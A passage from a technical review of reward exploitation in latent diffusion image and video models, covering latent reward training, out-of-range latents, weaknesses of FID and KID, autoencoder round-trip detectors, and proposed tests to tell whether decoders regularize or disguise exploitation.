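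In a comparison that did not involve the decoder, *CoRe* trained rewards on features from four different blocks of the generator and counted the updates before fewer than 30 percent of the videos moved. With the block 8 reward, the generator lasted 850 updates, and the reward agreed with held-out preference labels 76.4 percent of the time. With the block 16 reward, the generator lasted 290 updates, and agreement was 71.6 percent. The choice of features alone therefore changed how long the generator lasted by a factor of nearly three. Accuracy was not the only influence, since the block 4 reward was the least accurate, at 68.2 percent, but the generator lasted 420 updates with it, longer than with block 16.

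### Retraining the reward as the generator changes

The remedy in *CoRe* leaves the decoder out and keeps the reward up to date. Before each change to the generator, the program updates the small reward network ten times, each time on newly generated latents. Writing $\ell$ for the reward's raw score, $\hat x$ for a generated latent, $x^+$ for a preferred real video and $x^-$ for a poor real video, the loss is the average of

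$$\mathrm{softplus}\big(\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)\big)+0.5\,\mathrm{softplus}\big(\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{softplus}(u)=\log(1+e^u)$, which is small when $u$ is well below zero. All three inputs are latents at the same noise level. The loss is low when the preferred video scores above both the generated one and the poor one. The poor videos are real, with faults such as unstable motion, and they matter because a reward trained only to separate real from generated videos could ignore quality altogether.

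The generator also has a more modest goal. For each prompt, it tries to match the score of a real video:

$$\max\big(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat x)\big)$$

This term becomes zero once the generated latent scores as high as the real one, which happened on 44 percent of the generator's updates. An earlier version used a fixed target score of 0.9. Scores for both real and generated videos stayed near 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and the reward kept influencing every update. The full method also pulls the generated latent's features towards those of the matching real video and keeps the original training loss.

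Retraining the reward did not by itself keep the motion score high. With the fixed target and no pull towards real features, the score rose to 89.67 at step 300 and then fell to 19.44 by step 750. The full method had a motion score of 86.72 at step 600 and raised the total VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92.

Imaging quality did not recover in the same way. At 64.40, it was well below the original model's 67.91 and almost the same as in the anchored run that lost its motion. *CoRe* suggests that the generator was picking up the look of its lower-resolution training videos. The appendix lists two runs of the full method at step 600 with imaging quality of 61.2 and 61.5, neither of which matches the 64.40. According to the training details, each version of the generator's objective ran for only 100 updates after a shared warm-up. The unanchored runs took several hundred updates to collapse, so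 it is unclear how long the full method would remain stable.

These update counts also don't transfer directly to reward guidance. A fine-tuning update affects all later videos, whereas guidance changes one sample over a few dozen steps, and an unchanged diffusion network processes that sample after each step. The latent reward that Zhong and colleagues trained for guidance could still be applied to latents unlike its training data, because guidance produces such latents too. Generating guided samples in advance and adding them to the reward's training data would be one way to apply the remedy there.

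### Latents outside the decoder's usual range

When a reward reads latents directly, its gradient doesn't pass through the decoder, but the decoder still has to produce the final image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran into the consequences in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), while studying what individual channels inside Stable Diffusion 1.5 respond to. They used one channel's activation as the reward, changed a latent over 100 steps to maximize it, and then decoded the result.

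They left the decoder out of this optimization because backpropagating through it was roughly ten times slower. They also note that its convolutional blocks are a major source of checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A decoder can therefore add high-frequency patterns to the gradient as well as remove them, which is another reason to doubt that it provides reliable protection.

Stable Diffusion scales its latents so that their values roughly follow a standard normal distribution, mostly between −3 and 3. If they followed it exactly, only about 44 of the 16,384 numbers in a latent for a 512 by 512 image would fall outside that range. An optimizer can push many more outside it. Such values were rare in the decoder's training, and it turns them into oversaturated, overexposed images.

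Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried two penalties on the latent $z$:

$$R_{\text{range}}=\mathrm{mean}\big(\max(0,|z|-3)^2\big),\qquad R_{\text{moment}}=|\mathrm{mean}(z)|+\big|\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z)}-1\big|$$

Values between −3 and 3 add nothing to the range penalty, while a value of 5 contributes 4 to the average. A light range penalty reduced oversaturation for most of the channels tested, but heavier weights turned the colours grey. The moment penalty keeps the latent's mean near 0 and its standard deviation near 1. Its effects on single channels were inconsistent.

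Neither penalty depends on where the numbers are in the latent. Shuffling all the numbers in a real photograph's latent would leave both penalties unchanged, but the decoded picture would be unrecognizable. Keeping a latent within the usual range therefore helps against oversaturation but doesn't make the image realistic. In the experiments, the starting point mattered more. When the optimization began from random noise instead of a plausible image, every channel tested ended in high-frequency noise. Running the optimization for 1,000 or 2,000 steps also produced visible artifacts.

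Even with the chosen settings, most single channels produced images with little recognizable content. One channel reached an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use, and its images mixed fur, eyes, noses and feathers without forming a whole animal. Another reached 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5, and produced butterfly-like shapes at one noise level and only noise at two others.

Images with very high activations were not always meaningless. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also used a sparse autoencoder, which, unlike an image autoencoder, splits the activity of a network layer into many features, each ideally representing one thing. One feature reached 10.6, against a normal maximum of 3 to 4, and its images consistently showed diagonal strokes, matching the diagonal composition of the dataset images that normally activate it. An unusually high score therefore indicates that the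 optimizer has left the normal range, but someone still has to look at the image to judge whether it is meaningful. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye, for one layer of one model.

### Exploitation that still looks plausible

Liu and colleagues observed a subtler failure when they optimized their latent reward for longer. They used a reinforcement-learning method that needs only the reward's scores, not its gradient. PickScore, which again was not used in training, at first rose along with the latent reward but later stalled or fell. People also began to appear in images whose prompts had not asked for them, and images drifted towards an anime style when the prompt did not call for realism. Their examples come from step 780.

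One of these images might look fine on its own. An unrequested person can be well drawn, and anime is a legitimate style, so a viewer would notice the problem only by checking the prompt or looking at many images together. Penalizing out-of-range latents would probably not help, because ordinary pictures of people and anime scenes have latents within the normal range.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a latent reward may give too little weight to small pixel defects. They propose penalizing these "latent-invisible artifacts" with a light check on decoded images. Decoding would help here because the reward model could then score the finished picture.

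Liu and colleagues say that penalties for moving away from the original model delay exploitation, and this seems to be their main effect. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared runs with and without a KL penalty and found similar exploitation once the runs had reached similar rewards. It also found that preference rewards led to recurring styles, colours and visual templates, and it optimized several rewards together in response.

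Rewards that read decoded images can cause the same kind of drift. When Li and colleagues greatly increased the weight on HPSv2.1, with its gradient passing through the decoder, the images repeated the objects named in the prompt and became more saturated, but had no high-frequency noise. Too much weight on PickScore made the colours more muted.

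## Would the usual realism measures notice exploitation that passed through a decoder?

Researchers usually check guided images by comparing them with a set of real photographs, scoring how well they match the prompt, or asking people to judge them. Exploitation that passes through a decoder may leave smooth patterns, the same content repeated across many images, or a convincing picture of the wrong thing. Each of these checks can miss some of these problems.

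### Comparing sets of images

To compute FID, a program runs both sets of images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated images,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID compares only the mean and covariance of image features, so it is zero for any two sets that match on both, however different the images look. KID compares features using a polynomial kernel of degree three, so with unlimited samples it is zero if the features agree up to their third moments.

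In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from noise and optimized 512 small images to match the mean and covariance of real photographs' features. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for real photographs held out from the reference set.

A similar trick works on realistic images. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learned a single noise pattern to add to every image from a fixed generator. The pattern was clearly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also trained a generator to reduce the distance in Inception's features. Over 25,000 training steps, that distance fell by 29.4 percent while the distance in CLIP's features rose by 8.5 percent.

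In these experiments the optimizer targeted FID itself. Reward guidance has a different target, so it would benefit from the same weakness in FID only by accident, or because the reward network resembles Inception. A low FID doesn't prove that images are realistic, but these experiments don't show that FID usually overstates the realism of guided images.

FID can also get worse when individual images improve. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) calls this "sign reversal" and gives stronger classifier-free guidance as an example. Reward guidance is especially prone to it, because a user who asks for one person's face wants less variety than the reference set contains, and FID penalizes that difference. FID can also miss rare failures, since one fox turning blue in a thousand images barely changes the averages.

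The overshoot that Dandapanthula and Boffi derived makes samples cluster too tightly, and KID often misses small changes of this kind. In Chen's tests with 100 samples and 100 features, KID detected 5 to 25 percent reductions in spread less than a quarter of the time. Chen's replacement, ZID, combines six statistics about how similar the images are within each set, and indicates whether the generated set is too tightly clustered or too spread out. It correctly identified the loss of variety in DiT under strong classifier-free guidance. Since exact reward guidance also reduces variety, evaluators would still need to compare any loss that ZID flags with the reduction that exact guidance would produce.

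Another replacement uses several networks. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against ImageNet's training photographs, while the paper's own generator reaches 0.72. By FID, the generated images are more realistic than real ones, though people can still tell them apart. The paper therefore divides the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation photographs' distance, and averages this ratio over the feature spaces of six networks. Its best generator scored 1.89, where 1 would match the real photographs. If this measure is used to check reward guidance, the six networks shouldn't include the one behind the reward.

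KID's reliance on Inception features further weakens the results for MPGD's guided faces. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews evidence that these features, learned from ImageNet, can mislead on faces, and that FID underrates diffusion models' faces compared with human judgment. Precision, which looked good for DiT's repetitive birds, isn't a safe substitute. *Position* (2025) ran sanity checks on fidelity and diversity metrics, and every metric failed many of them.

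### Prompt scores, preference models and people

A score from a second network is useful only if that network makes different mistakes from the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* notes that HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and that the common aesthetic score comes from a small network on top of CLIP's features. ImageReward builds on a different network, BLIP, so after guidance with HPSv2 it should be a more independent check than PickScore.

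Even unrelated scorers can share a weakness, such as missing visual defects. The same paper collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as free of artifacts and the other as having defects such as distorted objects. A scorer got one point for ranking the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average about 0.5. HPS averaged 0.53, the aesthetic score 0.42, and ImageReward 0.68. A vision-language model with a prompt tuned for finding artifacts reached 0.80. A decoder can easily produce a bent tennis racket or an extra arm, so several preference scores could rise together while such defects accumulate.

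People are better at spotting an extra arm, but they still miss some changes. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, ran photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and the copies looked identical to the originals. Pandey then trained a small classifier on such copies. It flagged 98 percent of them when it used features from the middle layers of the recognition network DINOv3, but 50 percent when it used only the final layer. Human raters also tend to judge one image or pair at a time, so they are unlikely to notice a drift like the one towards anime that Liu and colleagues observed.

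### What a round trip reveals

The round-trip test comes from research on detecting generated images. An image from a latent diffusion model has already come out of a decoder, so encoding and decoding it again usually changes it very little. A photograph changes more because it contains detail that the decoder can't reproduce.

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, turned this difference into a detector that needs no training. For an image $x$, it computes

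$$\Delta(x)=d\big(x,D(E(x))\big)$$

where $d$ is a version of LPIPS. It repeats this with several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error. On 1,000 images from each of seven generators, the average precision was 0.992 (1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5 here). The next table gives the average precision with one autoencoder at a time.

| Images from | Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder | Kandinsky 2.1 autoencoder |
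|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.991 | 0.722 | 0.552 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.777 | 0.996 | 0.623 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.878 | 0.879 | 0.999 |

It might seem that a guided image with a low round-trip error must be realistic, but the error only limits how far the image is from the decoder's range. The reconstruction is itself a decoded image, so with ordinary pixel distance,

$$\min_z\|x-D(z)\|\ \le\ \|x-D(E(x))\|$$

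This inequality holds for every image and contains neither the reward nor the image's probability. In the two-pixel example, where realistic images are equally bright in both pixels, the absurd image $(1000,1000)$ has a round-trip error of zero. An exploited image from a latent diffusion model is also exactly in the decoder's range, and its round-trip error will be low if the encoder can recover its latent.

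Round-trip error can even be lower for the less realistic image. MPGD-Z adds back fine detail that its autoencoder couldn't reproduce, such as individual hairs. This makes a face look more natural but moves it out of the decoder's range, which raises the error. Blurring makes an image look less natural but lowers the error. When Pandey blurred real photographs from one benchmark, AEROBLADE flagged 48 percent of them as generated, at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of real images.

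*AEDR* (2025) passes an image through the autoencoder twice and divides the first reconstruction error by the second. The ratio should be high for a photograph, because the first pass loses detail that is already missing when the second begins. For a decoded image, both errors should be small and similar. Dividing should partly correct for images that are easy to reconstruct. The ratio would not help detect exploitation, since a guided image from a latent model has been through the decoder whether or not it exploits the reward.

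### Detection on newer images and autoencoders

Pandey measured how far an image's DINOv3 features move during a round trip through an autoencoder. This measure is less sensitive to blur than pixel error. With the generator's own decoder, it caught 94 to 100 percent of images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4, 2 and XL at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. With nearly identical decoders, it caught only 7 to 42 percent. With two published versions of the SDXL autoencoder, whose weights differ only slightly, it caught 7 and 100 percent of the same images. Pandey found the matching version only after the first one had failed.

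AEROBLADE did much worse in Pandey's tests than in its original paper. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected 56.8 percent of generated images on GenImage, 8.9 percent on Synthbuster and 5.2 percent on Chameleon, a collection of images from the web. Pandey had saved the GenImage and Synthbuster images as high-quality JPEGs, which disturbs the fine detail AEROBLADE relies on.

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) lists a score of exactly 50.0 for AEROBLADE on all ten generators in one comparison, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and GPT Image-2. Newer autoencoders can't be the whole explanation, because the ten also include Stable Diffusion 2.1, on which AEROBLADE was originally almost perfect. A detector that gives every image the same label scores exactly 50 percent on a balanced set, so these scores suggest a badly placed threshold.

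Better autoencoders probably make detection harder because they also reconstruct real photographs more accurately, but some error remains. *REED-VAE* (2025) encoded and decoded 179 images repeatedly and found that the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux still accumulated damage, though Flux's accumulated the least. None of these papers reports a clean test, which would apply FLUX.2's own autoencoder to uncompressed FLUX.2 images and choose the threshold from real photographs of the same size.

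### Tests that could separate the two readings

If the autoencoder is a regularizer, it makes the reward act through realistic changes. If it is a disguise, the exploitation continues in a form that a decoder can produce. These readings make different predictions:

| Test | Regularizer | Disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Compare methods at equal reward | Images guided through the autoencoder are more realistic | They are no more realistic, but their flaws are smoother |
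| Score with held-out reward models | Held-out scores rise with the reward | Held-out scores stall or fall |
| Decode the same latent with another decoder | Most of the gain in reward remains | Much of the gain disappears |
| Compare latents with those of encoded photographs | Guided latents stay within the normal spread | They drift outside it |
| Inspect frequency spectra | Spectra match those of similar unguided images | Extra energy appears in some frequency bands |

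Some published work comes close to the equal-reward test. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) compares DNO, which optimizes the input noise, with the researchers' own method, Null-TTA, which optimizes the text embedding that Stable Diffusion uses for an empty prompt. Both methods can reach an HPSv2 score of 0.375, and Kim and colleagues report better held-out scores for Null-TTA. They argue that pixels and latents are almost equally open to meaningless patterns that raise a reward, while text embeddings confine the changes to meaningful ones.

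Their comparison doesn't test that claim about pixels and latents, because both methods use the same decoder. Null-TTA also picks the best of three candidates at each step. In one ablation, its ImageReward score was 0.741 with three candidates and 0.585 with one, so part of its advantage may come from selection. No published experiment seems to compare guidance with and without an autoencoder at equal reward.

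Kim and colleagues also give an example of held-out scoring. When DNO maximized PickScore, PickScore rose from 0.218 to 0.289, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.23 to 5.08 and ImageReward rose only from 0.34 to 0.40. Null-TTA raised PickScore further, to 0.315, and ImageReward to 0.95. DNO's result fits the reading that a decoder can disguise exploitation, since its gradient passed through a decoder and the gain mostly did not carry over to the held-out scores.

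Rising held-out scores would be harder to interpret, because latent attacks on one classifier often work on others too. Held-out scores can also differ from human preferences. When both methods targeted PickScore, DAS, which samples with a set of competing candidates instead of optimizing the noise, had a much higher ImageReward than DNO (0.87 against 0.40). But in a user study with 16 participants, DNO had a slightly better average rank than DAS (2.04 against 2.15), and Null-TTA had the best (1.81).

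*GDRO* (2026) lowers the score of images that exploit a reward by combining that reward with a held-out evaluator, UnifiedReward. In one example, a generator trained to produce readable text got a perfect reward by letting the text dominate the picture. The correction depends on how good UnifiedReward is. In the test with 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 92 pairs.

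Swapping decoders would be easy with Stable Diffusion 1. Its original decoder, a fine-tuned replacement and OpenAI's consistency decoder all accept latents from the same encoder. Let $z_g$ be a guided latent and $z_u$ an unguided one from the same starting noise. If $D'$ is the substitute decoder, the share of the reward gain that survives is

$$\frac{R(D'(z_g))-R(D'(z_u))}{R(D(z_g))-R(D(z_u))}$$

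A low share would suggest that the reward responded to something peculiar to the original decoder, but a high share would not rule out exploitation, since a blue fox should stay blue in any decoder that works properly. Pandey's experiments, the closest published example, show that small differences between decoders leave measurable traces, but Pandey used the substitute decoders to copy finished images, not to decode guided latents.

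Encoded photographs alone are a poor baseline for the latent comparison. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (2026) treats generated latents and encoded real images as different distributions, and retrains the decoder to make images from generated latents look more real. The comparison therefore also needs unguided latents, or differences that were already there will be mistaken for effects of guidance. DNO's penalty, which Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, constrains the input noise, not the finished latent. Simple statistics of the finished latent would also miss an unrequested person drawn in an ordinary way. There appears to be no published comparison of reward-guided latents with both unguided latents and encoded photographs.

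Frequency spectra need a matching baseline too, because generators differ even without guidance. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), SPAI, a detector that learns the normal spectra of photographs, had an average precision of 98.1 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.3, 82.4 percent on Flux and 58.5 percent on Stable Diffusion 3. A normal high-frequency band wouldn't rule out exploitation, because the changes can be at low frequencies. Shaar and colleagues' latent attacks mostly made broad, gradual changes, and adding the same amount of blue to every pixel changes only the zero-frequency component, which is the image's average colour. Nobody seems to have published measurements comparing the spectra of reward-guided images with and without an autoencoder.
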